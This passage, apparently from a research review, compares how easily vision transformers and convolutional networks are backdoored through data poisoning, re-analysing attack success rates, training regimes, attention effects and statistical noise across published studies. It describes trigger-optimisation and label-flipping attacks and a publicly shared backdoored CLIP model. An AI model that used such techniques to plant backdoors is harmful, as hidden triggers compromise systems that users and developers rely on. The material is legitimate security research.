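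Even with that case set aside, convolutional networks vary a lot, but the two families could still differ on average. In the lightly poisoned experiments of Subramanya and colleagues, the convolutional networks were also far apart, yet ViT-Base was more vulnerable than all of them. Three convolutional networks and one or two transformers are a small sample for detecting such a difference.

The ImageNet results of Lee and colleagues, in which the ranking depended on the trigger, may not compare networks trained in the same way. Their ResNet's ASRs for BadNets and Blended, 75.9% and 98.6%, exactly match those Wu and colleagues had published for PreAct-ResNet18 with 0.1% of ImageNet poisoned. Lee and colleagues may therefore have taken these figures from the benchmark, and if so, the ResNet and the transformer may have been trained differently.

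### Equal success rates, different backdoors

Two networks with the same ASR can also respond differently when images are altered. Doan and colleagues divided test images into a grid and removed squares at random. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, ViT's clean accuracy fell only slightly even with nearly half of the image gone, but its BadNets ASR dropped markedly when only a small part was removed. The convolutional networks lost more clean accuracy, but their ASR fell less.

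Doan and colleagues turned this into a detector that flags an image if its classification changes too often as squares disappear. On CIFAR-10 it caught about 90% of triggered images on ViT and 89% on ResNet18, but it wrongly flagged only 0.5% of clean images on ViT, compared with 10.7% on ResNet18. ViT's advantage was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, where the detector wrongly flagged 35% of clean images on ViT and 44% on ResNet18.

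That fits the finding of Subramanya and colleagues that covering the most important image region blocks patch triggers far better on transformers than on convolutional networks. But backdoored transformers are not necessarily easier to repair in general. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored ViT-B/16 on clean images, the BadNets ASR fell to 8.8%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.6% to 42.0%. They had kept their settings for convolutional networks, which may have been far too aggressive for a pretrained ViT. Another defence, which tries to isolate poisoned images early in training and then unlearn them, left the Blended backdoor on the ViT intact, with an ASR of 99.8%.

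## How pretraining and fine-tuning change the result

The studies that disagree about transformers also used different training methods. Some researchers attacked networks already trained on more than a million photographs, while others started from random weights. Some let the poisoned data change every weight, but Subramanya and colleagues let it change only the final layer in their main experiment.

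### What each regime measures

With a frozen backbone, the pretrained network turns each image x into a fixed list of features f(x), and the victim trains only a weight vector w and an offset b for each class. The score of class c is w_c · f(x) + b_c. Adding a trigger shifts the features by δ = f(x′) − f(x). A triggered image can move from its source class s to the target class t only if this shift outweighs the evidence for the true class:

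(w_t − w_s) · δ > (w_s − w_t) · f(x) + b_s − b_t

Poisoned data can change w and b, but δ depends only on the pretrained network. If the trigger shifts the features of every image in roughly the same direction, the final layer can easily learn to detect the trigger. If the shift is tiny or differs from image to image, training the final layer for longer won't help much.

In their supplement, Subramanya and colleagues report how often the trigger overrode the rest of the picture. Under HTBA, ViT-Base assigned 61.4% of the triggered images to the target class and 21.4% to their true class, while PatchConv assigned 38.4% to the target class and 44.8% to the true one. Both networks assigned about 17% to other classes, so PatchConv's lower attack success rate comes from classifying more of the triggered images correctly.

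In full fine-tuning, the poisoned data can also change f, and therefore δ. How much the features change depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps, so a low ASR may only mean that training stopped early. Only training from scratch tests an architecture without pretrained features, and the result still depends on the training recipe.

### The same transformer, frozen and from scratch

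Subramanya and colleagues ran BadNets on ViT-Small and ResMLP in both regimes:

| Network | ASR, frozen backbone | ASR, trained from scratch | Clean accuracy when backdoored from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 69.0% | 98.4% | 75.5% |
| ResMLP | 27.0% | 89.2% | 73.4% |

ResMLP looked by far the most robust network when its backbone was frozen, but when trained from scratch, it learned the backdoor and misclassified nine in ten triggered images. Its low ASR in the main experiment is therefore due more to its pretrained features, which evidently made the trigger hard for a linear layer to detect, than to a limit on what the architecture can learn.

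The experiments differed in more than the training regime. Training from scratch took 50 epochs, compared with ten for the frozen networks. If the number of poisoned images stayed at 600, the network processed poisoned images 30,000 times instead of 6,000. The from-scratch results also average over five pairs of source and target classes, rather than the ten in the main experiment.

The choice of pairs can't explain the 62-point rise in ResMLP's ASR. In the HTBA results for ViT-Base, the five easiest of the ten pairs average 72.8% and the five hardest 50.0%, so picking five pairs could shift the ten-pair average by about 11 points at most. Longer training is harder to rule out as a cause, because no experiment trained a final layer for 50 epochs on frozen features.

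The gap in attack success between ViT-Small and ResMLP fell from 42 points in the frozen regime to nine from scratch, but this may be mostly a ceiling effect. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) were about six times higher on ViT-Small in the frozen regime and about seven times higher from scratch, so on that scale the transformer's extra vulnerability hardly changed. The second ratio is rough because it comes from only 250 images (five pairs with 50 test images each), and the attack failed on only four of them for ViT-Small and 27 for ResMLP.

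The from-scratch experiment didn't include a convolutional network, so it's unclear how the main ranking would have changed. With a frozen backbone, ResNet50 had a BadNets ASR of 52.4%, about midway between ResMLP and ViT-Small. Its ASR might also have risen to around 90% or more if it had been trained from scratch, which would have left little of the original gap.

### How quickly pretrained features change

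The results of fine-tuning experiments depend heavily on when training stops. Karayalçin and colleagues fine-tuned DeiT-Small and Swin-Small for five epochs with BadNets and 20 with WaNet. A researcher who stopped both attacks after five epochs might have concluded that these transformers resist invisible triggers like WaNet's.

They chose five and 20 epochs to get working backdoors and did not measure the minimum needed. They also did not fine-tune a convolutional network in the same way. A pretrained ResNet might need the extra time for WaNet too, in which case the delay would not be specific to transformers.

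Training curves from a convolutional network suggest that networks don't always learn triggers in the same order. Wu and colleagues tracked the loss on clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images while training PreAct-ResNet18. For Blended and for SIG, which adds a wave pattern to the whole image, the loss usually fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For BadNets, which adds a small patch, it fell more slowly on poisoned images, even though the finished backdoor worked well. This network thus learned full-image triggers faster than a small patch. The transformers of Karayalçin and colleagues took longer to learn WaNet, which also covers the full image, but the two studies used different triggers, datasets and starting weights.

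*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* offers a reason why fine-tuning could make backdoors easier to plant. It argues that clean and backdoor knowledge are separate from the start because the pretrained network already handles the clean images. The loss on clean images is therefore low when fine-tuning begins, and the poisoned images drive most of the weight changes. When training starts from random weights, the loss is high on both clean and poisoned images, so both affect the early updates.

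The defence in that paper gives this account some support. It adds a side branch of six transformer blocks, meant to absorb the backdoor while the original network keeps its clean knowledge. On three ViTs fine-tuned on ImageNet, this cut the ASR to around 1% or less and barely affected clean accuracy. But two of the same ViTs had learned almost nothing from BadNets at a 1% poison rate, so a low clean loss at the start doesn't guarantee that a model will learn the backdoor.

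The account also fits some fine-tuning experiments better than others. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet models on ImageNet itself, so their networks started with a low clean loss. Doan and colleagues moved models from ImageNet-21k to smaller datasets with different classes, so their networks needed new final layers and had to learn the clean task and the trigger together.

### Attacks that change only the labels

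Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, tested an attack called FLIP on a frozen ViT. The attacker changes labels but no images, so the victim never trains on an image with the trigger. To choose which labels to change, Jha et al. first trained surrogate models on ordinary poisoned images. They then searched for wrong labels on clean images that would push the surrogates' weights in much the same direction as the poisoned images had.

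The trigger is a faint wave pattern meant to make a model classify CIFAR-10 trucks as deer. In the table, all labels come from a surrogate ResNet-32, and each attack success rate (ASR) is an average over ten training runs.

| Labels changed | Share of training set | ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 | ViT-B/16, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 36.0% | 10.0% | 6.4% |
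| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 60.0% | 23.1% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 86.9% | 47.5% | 31.1% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 98.0% | 63.0% | 40.2% |

ResNet-32 has an unfair disadvantage because the attacker designed the labels for it. ResNet-18 is a better comparison because, like the ViT, it differs from the surrogate. With 1,500 changed labels, ResNet-18's attack success rate is still 58 points above the ViT's.

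However, Jha and colleagues trained the convolutional networks and the ViT differently. They trained the convolutional networks from random weights for 200 epochs, with settings meant to reach nearly 100% accuracy on the training data. To reach that accuracy, a network has to fit almost every wrong label, and in doing so it can learn new features that respond to the trigger. The ViT started with ImageNet features, and they trained only its final linear layer. A linear layer can't fit an arbitrary set of wrong labels, so it may have failed to fit many of them.

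As the number of changed labels rose from 150 to 1,500, clean accuracy fell from 95.4% to 94.3% on the ViT and from 93.9% to 91.8% on ResNet-18. The ViT's smaller drop is weak evidence that it learned fewer of the wrong labels.

VGG-19 complicates any explanation based on architecture. It is a convolutional network trained from scratch, yet its ASR of 63.0% is closer to the ViT's than to ResNet-18's. A mismatch with the surrogate explains little of this, because designing the labels on VGG-19 itself raised its ASR only to 69.5%. On the ViT, labels designed on VGG-19 reached an ASR of 30.7% at 1,500 changes, no better than labels designed on ResNet-32.

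The trigger also matters. When Jha and colleagues replaced the wave with three altered pixels, 1,500 labels designed on a ResNet-32 gave an ASR of only 29.9% on that same architecture, lower than the frozen ViT's 40.2% with the wave.

The most informative addition to the experiment would be a frozen ResNet with ImageNet features. An ASR near 40% would suggest that the frozen backbone protected the ViT, and one near 98% would suggest that the architecture did. Without that test, the experiment shows only that label changes designed on a small ResNet can partly backdoor a ViT with frozen features.

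### Both families from random weights

Two sets of experiments trained both transformers and convolutional networks from scratch, but they tested different kinds of backdoor. Lee and colleagues used pattern triggers on CIFAR-10, and WaNet was much less successful on their Tiny DeiT than on their ResNet18. Features learned in pretraining can't explain that weak result, since the DeiT wasn't pretrained, but a training recipe that suited the DeiT less well than the ResNet could.

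Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, trained 14 clean and 14 backdoored models of each of three architectures on CIFAR-10. For each backdoored model, they added images from a group of related CIFAR-100 classes, such as a family of animals or household objects, to one CIFAR-10 class, without adding any pattern to the images. The roughly 2,500 extra images made up just under 5% of the enlarged training set. ASR here is the share of backdoor images that the model assigns to the chosen class.

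| Architecture | Clean accuracy | ASR | ASR divided by clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96% | 92% | 0.96 |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 90% | 84% | 0.93 |
| ViT | 82% | 78% | 0.95 |

The ViT has the lowest ASR, but the last column suggests that this is because it was a weaker classifier. To activate this backdoor, a network has to recognise new pictures of a natural category, which is much the same skill as ordinary classification, and the ViT was worse at both by about the same proportion. The results therefore offer little evidence that a ViT resists backdoors better than a convolutional network with the same clean accuracy.

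The training recipes also differed. Berta and colleagues trained WideResNet with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for at most 100 epochs, with a learning rate that started at 0.1. They trained the ViT for 400 epochs with AdamW, an optimiser that sets the step size separately for each weight, at a learning rate of 0.001. These choices are sensible for the two designs, but they mean that even comparing models trained from scratch doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

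### BackdoorBench's starting weights

The low accuracy of a ViT trained only on CIFAR-10 helps with a puzzle in BackdoorBench. Wu and colleagues report these accuracies for models trained on clean data:

| Dataset | PreAct-ResNet18 | VGG19-BN | ConvNeXt-tiny | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.4% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0% | 66.5% | 73.5% | 84.6% |
| GTSRB | 98.1% | 98.0% | 97.6% | 98.8% |
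| Tiny ImageNet | 57.8% | 44.9% | 66.1% | 77.0% |

BackdoorBench reports using only "the basic training setting for each model", which doesn't specify the starting weights. The README on its code page lists the architectures but not their starting weights either. The accuracies suggest that its ViT-B/16 was pretrained. It is 14.6 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10 than the ViT that Berta and colleagues trained for 400 epochs. Their ViT was much smaller, but a larger transformer generally needs more data, so size is unlikely to explain the gap with only 50,000 training images.

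The benchmark's history also makes it very probable that the ViTs in the later version were pretrained. In the supplement to the 2022 version, Wu and colleagues used an ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B/16. *Long Tailed Backdoor Attack* (2026), which links to that version of the code, also uses an ImageNet-pretrained ViT and attributes the ViT's higher accuracy than ResNet18 to the pretraining. It is less clear whether ConvNeXt-tiny was pretrained, because it beats PreAct-ResNet18 by eight points on Tiny ImageNet but is slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

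If so, BackdoorBench's results at low poison rates come from fine-tuning for ViTs, but probably from training from scratch for PreAct-ResNet18. The weak backdoors that Karayalçin and colleagues found in ViTs at a 1% poison rate could be due to the architecture or to its pretraining. They chose public models partly to avoid bias from their own training decisions, but these models still reflect BackdoorBench's decisions.

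Pretraining may also help explain why the backdoors were weak more often on CIFAR-10 than on Tiny ImageNet. The classes in Tiny ImageNet come from ImageNet, so an ImageNet-pretrained ViT can already distinguish them. By the reasoning in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the poisoned images would then account for more of the early training. Tiny ImageNet's larger number of poisoned images and their greater density in the target class are equally plausible reasons.

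### Unequal training recipes

Researchers have met this problem before, both in data poisoning and in comparisons of transformers with convolutional networks. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested poisoning and backdoor attacks under the same conditions in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021). They found that the attacks' success depended heavily on the experimental setup, and that attacks that worked in their original settings might not work in realistic ones.

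*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) studied adversarial attacks, which alter test images to fool a model without poisoning its training data. Convolutional networks trained with the transformers' recipe resisted these attacks about as well as transformers, which had a reputation for being more robust. Even with the same recipe, transformers kept an advantage on images unlike the training data.

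FLIP shows how much the optimiser alone can matter in a backdoor experiment. With 500 changed labels, designed on the victim's own architecture, Jha and colleagues measured these ASRs:

| Victim's optimiser | ResNet-32 | ResNet-18 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 87.2% | 49.0% | 38 points |
| Adam | 80.6% | 65.6% | 15 points |

Changing the optimiser, along with its learning rate and schedule, removed more than half of the gap between two ResNets by lowering the ASR on one and raising it on the other. Since researchers often train convolutional networks with SGD and transformers with a relative of Adam, a gap of 20 or 30 points between the families could be partly due to the optimiser.

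There is no agreed way to make the recipes fair. Wu and colleagues argue for keeping each method's settings fixed across experiments, because a full search would need enormous computing power and users of a method couldn't repeat that search. Fixed settings make results easier to reproduce, but they can suit one architecture much better than another, as the poor clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B3 in the same benchmark suggests. Tuning each network separately gives better classifiers but changes the recipe along with the architecture, so a careful comparison would report results from both approaches.

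The next table sets out the starting weights and training of the main comparisons. "Random" means training from scratch.

| Study | Convolutional networks start from | Transformers start from | Weights trained, epochs and learning rate | Poison rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subramanya and colleagues, main experiment | Pretrained, recipes may differ | Pretrained, recipes may differ | Final layer, 10 epochs | 0.05% |
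| Yuan and colleagues | ImageNet | ImageNet | All, 1 epoch at 0.00001 | 10% |
| Doan and colleagues | ImageNet-21k | ImageNet-21k | All, 50 epochs in the defence tests | Under 10% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2022 | Random | ImageNet | All, 100 epochs for the ResNet | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Random | Random | All | 5% for WaNet |
| Lin and colleagues | Apparently random | Apparently random | All, 90 epochs from 0.1 | 0.16% to 0.62% |
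| Jha and colleagues | Random | ImageNet | All for convolutional networks, final layer for the ViT; 200 epochs from 0.1 (ResNets), 0.01 (VGG) or 0.05 (ViT) | 0.3% to 3%, labels only |
| Berta and colleagues | Random | Random | All; up to 100 epochs from 0.1 (WideResNet), 400 at 0.001 (ViT) | About 5% |

Subramanya and colleagues ran the only experiment that froze the backbones of both families. They used a poison rate of 0.05% and found large gaps. The two experiments that fine-tuned both families from the same pretraining data used rates around 10%, and most of their gaps were small. The exception was the faint overlay that Yuan and colleagues tested, which produced a large gap after full fine-tuning at a high poison rate, though they fine-tuned for only one epoch. Because the training regime and the poison rate changed together, the table can't show which was responsible for the difference.

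Two networks pretrained on the same photographs can still differ in how many epochs they train for and which random crops and colour changes they see. If this training teaches one network to ignore small local patterns, a patch trigger may be harder to detect in its features, and the cause would have little to do with convolution or attention.

### Comparisons that would separate the causes

The simplest missing test is to run the from-scratch experiment by Subramanya and colleagues on a ResNet50, with the same 600 poisoned images, class pairs and 50 epochs. A second run with frozen backbones, also for 50 epochs, would separate the effect of training the features from the effect of longer exposure to the poisoned images. The experiment would also need to be run with fewer poisoned images, because ViT-Small's attack success rate was already 98.4%, which leaves little room to measure a difference.

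Researchers could fine-tune a ResNet and a ViT from comparable ImageNet weights at several learning rates and record the ASR after every epoch. This would show whether a transformer that resists an overlay or a warp is only slower to learn it. Some runs would need to use poison rates at or below 1%, because neither Doan and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues compared the two families at those rates.

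*Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024) uses ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt backbones of different sizes, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Its attack uses prompts added to a pretrained model, so its results don't show whether transformers are easier to backdoor with ordinary poisoned training data. Attacking the same three backbones with BadNets and WaNet would be a useful test of that.

An attacker might also poison the pretraining data, such as the captioned images used to train CLIP models, whose features victims often reuse unchanged. The frozen backbone then already contains the backdoor when the victim receives it, so a high ASR would reflect how well the network learned the trigger during pretraining.

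One such model is a CLIP ViT-B/16 that hanxunh shared on Hugging Face. It was trained on about three million captioned images, of which 0.1%, or roughly 3,000, carried a BadNets trigger linked to the word "banana". The example code places a 16-pixel trigger 112 pixels from the top and left edges, where it covers exactly one token. Yuan and colleagues found that DeiTs were most sensitive to triggers aligned this way. A fair comparison with a CLIP ResNet would need the same captions and poisoned images for both models, and should include a trigger that straddles tokens.

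## Whether self-attention causes the difference

Subramanya et al. and Yuan et al. both blame self-attention for the weaknesses they found in transformers. Comparing finished models is a poor test of this because their training recipes differ as well as their architectures. Subramanya et al. also ran a better test, changing only the attention layers. Its results suggest that a small ViT was easier to backdoor with attention than with a simpler way of mixing tokens. The test did not include convolution, so it doesn't settle the comparison between transformers and convolutional networks.

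### How one token could dominate

Self-attention computes new mixing weights for every image. The new content of token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(X) vⱼ

where vⱼ is the value of token j, and the weight aᵢⱼ(X) depends on the image X. In ResMLP, the corresponding step is

yᵢ = Σⱼ mᵢⱼ xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the content of token j. Training sets the weights mᵢⱼ, which then stay the same for every image. A convolution also has fixed weights, but they cover only nearby positions.

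Subramanya and colleagues suggest that input-dependent weights let a few tokens containing the trigger dominate the features. In an image with 196 tokens, each token gets a weight of about 0.5% if all the attention scores are equal. If the trigger's token scores 5 points higher than the rest, the softmax gives it e⁵/(e⁵ + 195), or 43%. If it scores 8 points higher, it gets 94%. With fixed weights, a corner token gets the same weight whether it contains a trigger or blue sky, so the trigger can gain influence only through the content of its token.

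This makes a backdoor easier to explain in a transformer, but other networks can be backdoored too. Networks with fixed mixing weights also have nonlinear layers, which can amplify an unusual input. ResMLP, one such network, learned the BadNets backdoor well when trained from scratch, so token dominance may help an attacker but isn't required.

### Replacing attention in a small ViT

Subramanya and colleagues replaced the self-attention layers of ViT-Small with ResMLP's mixing layers, which they call MLP layers. They kept the rest of the ViT, including its normalisation, class token and position information. They pretrained both versions from scratch on ImageNet and then measured how well three attacks worked:

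| Measure | With self-attention | With MLP mixing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets ASR | 69.0% | 54.4% | −14.6 points |
| HTBA ASR | 56.2% | 37.4% | −18.8 points |
| WaNet ASR | 27.4% | 20.4% | −7.0 points |
| Clean accuracy before the attack | 78.2% | 72.7% | −5.5 points |

The ASR fell under all three attacks, from an average of 50.9% to 37.4%. This took ViT-Small from above the three convolutional networks in the main experiment to slightly below them. If attention accounts for the drop, its effect is large enough to explain the gap between the families in that experiment.

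The swap also made the network a worse classifier, though it weakened the attack more. Clean accuracy fell by about 7% of its original value, and the ASRs by 21% to 33% of theirs. The two drops may still be connected, because each version learned its own features during pretraining, and with a frozen backbone the ASR depends on whether those features capture the trigger. The MLP version may resist the attack because its weights don't change with the input, or because it learned poorer features overall.

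The swap closed about a third of the gap between ViT-Small and ResMLP under BadNets and a little over half under HTBA, so it does not account for all of ResMLP's resistance. The models also differ in other ways, including ResMLP's simpler normalisation and lack of a class token, and any of these could matter.

The experiment also covers only one model size. Under WaNet, ViT-Base's ASR is 14 points higher than ViT-Small's, twice the effect of removing attention. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, ViT-Base was also far easier to backdoor than ViT-Small at a 1% poison rate. The swap might therefore have a much larger or smaller effect at another size.

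### Whether the trigger captures attention

PatchConv, which uses attention only to pool its final features, was about as vulnerable as the convolutional networks, whereas CaiT was closer to ViT-Base. Perhaps PatchConv's convolutions mix the trigger with its surroundings before attention acts on it, but PatchConv and CaiT differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this explanation.

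Subramanya and colleagues found less overlap between the trigger and the most influential region in their HTBA interpretation maps for PatchConv (0.27) than for ViT-Base or CaiT. The three networks rank in the same order by attack success rate as by overlap, as token dominance would predict.

However, each map highlights evidence for the class the network predicted. When an attack fails, the map should highlight evidence for some other class, so a low ASR by itself lowers the average overlap. If failed attacks contribute no overlap, dividing each network's overlap by its ASR gives the average for successful attacks. This average is 0.70 for PatchConv, 0.77 for ViT-Base and 0.81 for CaiT, so most of the difference between them disappears. The same calculation gives only 0.35 for VGG16 and 0.11 for ResNet50, so the contrast with convolutional networks remains.

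In another experiment, Subramanya and colleagues kept ViT-Base's attention layers but changed its training. Dropping the most influential tokens during training lowered the HTBA ASR from 61.4% to 42.0%, about as large a fall as removing attention caused in ViT-Small. This suggests that a transformer can learn to rely less on a few tokens. But covering the influential region with a black square during training, which should have a similar effect, lowered the ASR only to 59.0%.

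The token-dropping run may also have used fewer class pairs. Its reported accuracy of 88.33% on source-class images is impossible with ten pairs of 50 images each, but possible with six. Even the six hardest pairs average about 52% on the ordinary ViT-Base, so the choice of pairs can't explain the whole drop.

Yuan and colleagues changed the trigger instead, optimising it to attract attention. On DeiT-T, their BadViT trigger had an ASR of 95.3% at a poison rate of 0.2%, or about 2,600 images. A white square of the same size in the same place failed even at a poison rate of 1%. The optimised trigger had almost no effect on a clean DeiT-T, so it didn't already resemble the target class.

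This is good evidence that attracting attention helps an attacker, but the two triggers also differ in colour and texture, so a convolutional network might learn the optimised one faster too. BadViT's main tests include LeViT, a hybrid that puts convolutional layers before its attention layers, but no purely convolutional network. LeViT's ASR was 100% at a 10% poison rate, which is too high to show whether the convolutions helped.

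*DBIA* (2021) also optimises its trigger to attract attention, and reports an attempt to transfer the attack to convolutional networks. These have no attention map, so methods such as Grad-CAM would supply one. The ASR was 33.7% on ResNet50 and 33.2% on VGG19, and clean accuracy fell by 12 and 18 points respectively. These results suggest that this attack depends on attention, not that convolutional networks are hard to backdoor, since plain white squares worked well on the ResNet-50 that Yuan and colleagues tested.

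### The backdoor as a direction inside a ViT

The direction that Karayalçin and colleagues extracted from backdoored ViT-Base models is a list of numbers giving how much the trigger typically changes each internal activation at a given layer. They tested whether it had a causal effect by adding it to clean images' activations at one layer. Adding it to all tokens sent 93.7% of the images to the target class, compared with 67.6% when they added it only to the class token.

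They then removed the direction from the weights. For each matrix W that adds information to the tokens, the new matrix is

W_new = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. After this change, the layer can no longer write anything along r̂. Across the 33 models whose attacks had worked at least 90% of the time, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell by less than a point. For most of these attacks, then, a single direction carries nearly the whole backdoor.

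The direction also shows that when the trigger's information reaches the class token depends on the type of trigger. For fixed patterns such as BadNets and Blended, changing all tokens works from the earliest layers, but changing only the class token has little effect until later, so the information evidently stays in the image tokens for much of the network. For WaNet, SSBA and BppAttack, which make small changes across the whole image, the information reaches the class token earlier, around the fifth or sixth of the 12 layers in the case of SSBA.

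The earlier arrival fits the view of Karayalçin and colleagues that a ViT can detect such changes in each token separately. DeiT-Small and Swin-Small showed the same contrast between BadNets and WaNet. (Swin has no class token, so there they used the average of all tokens.)

The late arrival of a BadNets trigger is consistent with one version of the attention hypothesis, in which transformers preserve small details deep into the network. It is harder to reconcile with the version in which a trigger token dominates the class token from the first layers onwards. The removal experiment can't separate the effect of attention from that of the per-token networks, because it edited the outputs of both together.

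A study of ViTs alone cannot explain a difference between ViTs and convolutional networks. Attention is the only way for information to pass from the image tokens to a ViT's class token, so any successful backdoor in a ViT must use it. A ResNet has no attention and still learns backdoors by another route. Finding out whether that route is easier or harder to exploit requires measurements on both kinds of network.

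A compact internal signal may not be unique to transformers either. Wu and colleagues looked for individual neurons in convolutional networks that respond most strongly to triggered images, and a single neuron is one possible direction. The results of Karayalçin and colleagues also come mostly from attacks that had already succeeded, so they describe how a finished backdoor works. That may have little to do with how much poisoned data the network needed to learn it.

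### Two comparisons that come close

Lee and colleagues came closest to replacing input-dependent mixing with convolution when they compared two networks, Vim and MambaOut. Vim scans the tokens in sequence instead of using self-attention. It keeps a running memory, and each token's content affects how much the memory changes. MambaOut leaves out this memory and relies on convolutions with gates, which scale the features up or down.

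Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the tiny, ImageNet-pretrained versions of Vim and MambaOut. With 2% of ImageNet poisoned, or about 25,600 images, BadNets had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.2% on Vim and 35.3% on MambaOut. With 1% poisoned, Blended had an ASR of 86.4% on Vim and 73.3% on MambaOut. MambaOut trained for ten epochs and Vim for three, so undertraining is unlikely to explain MambaOut's lower ASRs.

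The large gap under BadNets fits the idea that input-dependent mixing helps a small trigger dominate. A third trigger, made of faint single pixels repeated in every token, had an ASR of about 98% on both networks. This also fits, because a trigger present in every token can work without any one token dominating, but with both rates so close to 100%, a difference between the networks would be hard to detect.

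Other results from Lee and colleagues fit less well. When they trained the networks from scratch on traffic signs, BadNets had a higher ASR on MambaOut (60.4%) than on Vim (48.5%). On ResNet18, which also mixes positions by convolution, it reached 100% in the same test. So convolution alone doesn't protect a network, and MambaOut's resistance on ImageNet may have come from its gates, its pretraining or some other part of its design. Vim and MambaOut are also an imperfect comparison, because Vim has tokens and a class token like a ViT, while MambaOut builds on ConvNeXt. Model size matters too, since the ASR of BadNets on ImageNet was 17 points lower on a larger Vim (82.4%) than on the tiny one.

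*Poisoning the Pixels* compares attention and convolution in more closely matched networks, though for image segmentation. Its attention network, Swin-T, and its convolutional network, ConvNeXt-T, both build up features in stages from local regions and have the same kind of output network. ASR here is the share of targeted pixels that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Across six attacks, the two networks' ASRs ranged from about 91% to 98% and differed by at most 0.6 points on any attack. ViT-Base, which uses global attention, had ASRs 1.2 to 1.8 points below those of ConvNeXt-T.

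On this evidence, replacing local convolution with local attention made almost no difference. But the poison rate was apparently 20%, high enough to hide a difference in how quickly the networks learn. Even at 5%, attacks on ConvNeXt-T succeeded 85% to 93% of the time. The experiment would be more informative at a poison rate where they succeed only about half the time.

### How to test convolution directly

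The most direct experiment would extend the swap by Subramanya and colleagues. A ViT-Small's tokens form a 14-by-14 grid, so a convolution over that grid could replace each attention layer while the rest of the network stayed the same. The class token lies outside the grid, so every version would have to average its grid tokens at the end instead of using the class token. Researchers could then train three versions with the same recipe, one each with attention, MLP mixing and convolution, and attack each with the same small amounts of poisoned data.

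If the convolutional version had an ASR as low as the MLP version's, fixed weights would be the likely reason. If its ASR matched the attention version's, the original result would have more to do with MLP mixing than with attention. The reverse swap, replacing a ConvNeXt's filters with local attention, would test whether the effect also appears in a network designed around convolution.

Researchers can test token dominance itself without retraining. They would run a clean image through a backdoored ViT and record all the attention weights, then run the same image with the trigger while forcing the network to use the recorded weights. The trigger could still change the content of its tokens, but it could not attract extra attention. If dominance drives the backdoor, the ASR should fall sharply. A further run, using weights recorded from an image with a harmless square, would show how much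 of the fall comes simply from interfering with the network.

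## Whether the reported gaps exceed noise and differences in clean accuracy

An attack success rate (ASR) depends partly on chance, because it varies with which images the researchers tested and poisoned and with randomness in training. A gap in ASR between two networks is evidence about their architectures only if it is larger than chance would produce. Each network's accuracy on ordinary images and how much the attack lowers it also matter.

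### Ten class pairs and 500 test images

Subramanya and colleagues tested each backdoor on the validation images of its source class, of which ImageNet has 50. Ten pairs of classes therefore gave about 500 triggered images for each network and attack. If a backdoor's true success rate is p, the standard error of a rate measured on n random images is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For BadNets, the standard error is 2.1 points on ViT-Base (69.6%) and 2.2 on VGG16 (63.0%). The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 3.0 points, so the 6.6-point gap is about 2.2 standard errors. Two equally vulnerable networks would differ by two or more standard errors about once in 20 comparisons. The 17.2-point gap between ViT-Base and ResNet50 is about 5.7 standard errors, far too large for the choice of test images to explain.

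This calculation treats the 500 images as interchangeable, but they belong to ten separate backdoors, and some pairs of classes are much easier to attack than others. Under HTBA, the standard deviation across pairs was 11.5 points for ResNet18 and 22.8 for PatchConv. Subramanya and colleagues expected this variation because difficulty depends on how similar the two classes are. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that success rates changed dramatically when they drew class pairs at random.

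The supplement by Subramanya and colleagues gives the HTBA results needed to subtract one network's ASR from the other's for each of the ten pairs. ViT-Base's ASR is higher than ResNet50's by 26.6 points on average, with a standard error of 5.9 points (the gaps' standard deviation of 18.7 divided by √10). Testing only 50 images per pair would on its own produce a standard deviation of about 9 points, so most of the variation comes from the pairs themselves or from the separate training runs.

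| HTBA comparison | Gap | Standard errors, images only | Standard errors, using the ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base over ResNet50 | 26.6 points | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| ViT-Base over ResNet18 | 19.6 points | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| ResNet18 over ResNet50 | 7.0 points | 2.3 | 1.2 |

With only ten pairs, a gap must be at least about 2.3 standard errors to meet the same one-in-20 standard. ViT-Base's leads over both ResNets are well above that. The gap between the two ResNets seems meaningful when the standard error accounts only for variation among images, but not when it accounts for variation among pairs.

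The gap between ViT-Base and VGG16 under BadNets is almost the same size, so it should be treated with the same caution. The supplement has no per-pair results for BadNets, but if the BadNets gaps vary as much as the HTBA ones, ViT-Base leads VGG16 by only about 1.1 standard errors, ResNet18 by 2.3 and ResNet50 by 2.9. The claim that ViT-Base is easier to backdoor with a patch trigger is therefore well supported against ResNet50, borderline against ResNet18 and weak against VGG16.

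All ten backdoors on ViT-Base started from one set of pretrained weights, and all ten on ResNet50 started from another. A ResNet50 pretrained with a different random seed might have features that respond more or less strongly to the trigger, and testing more pairs on the same weights would not remove this uncertainty.

### Large test sets, single training runs

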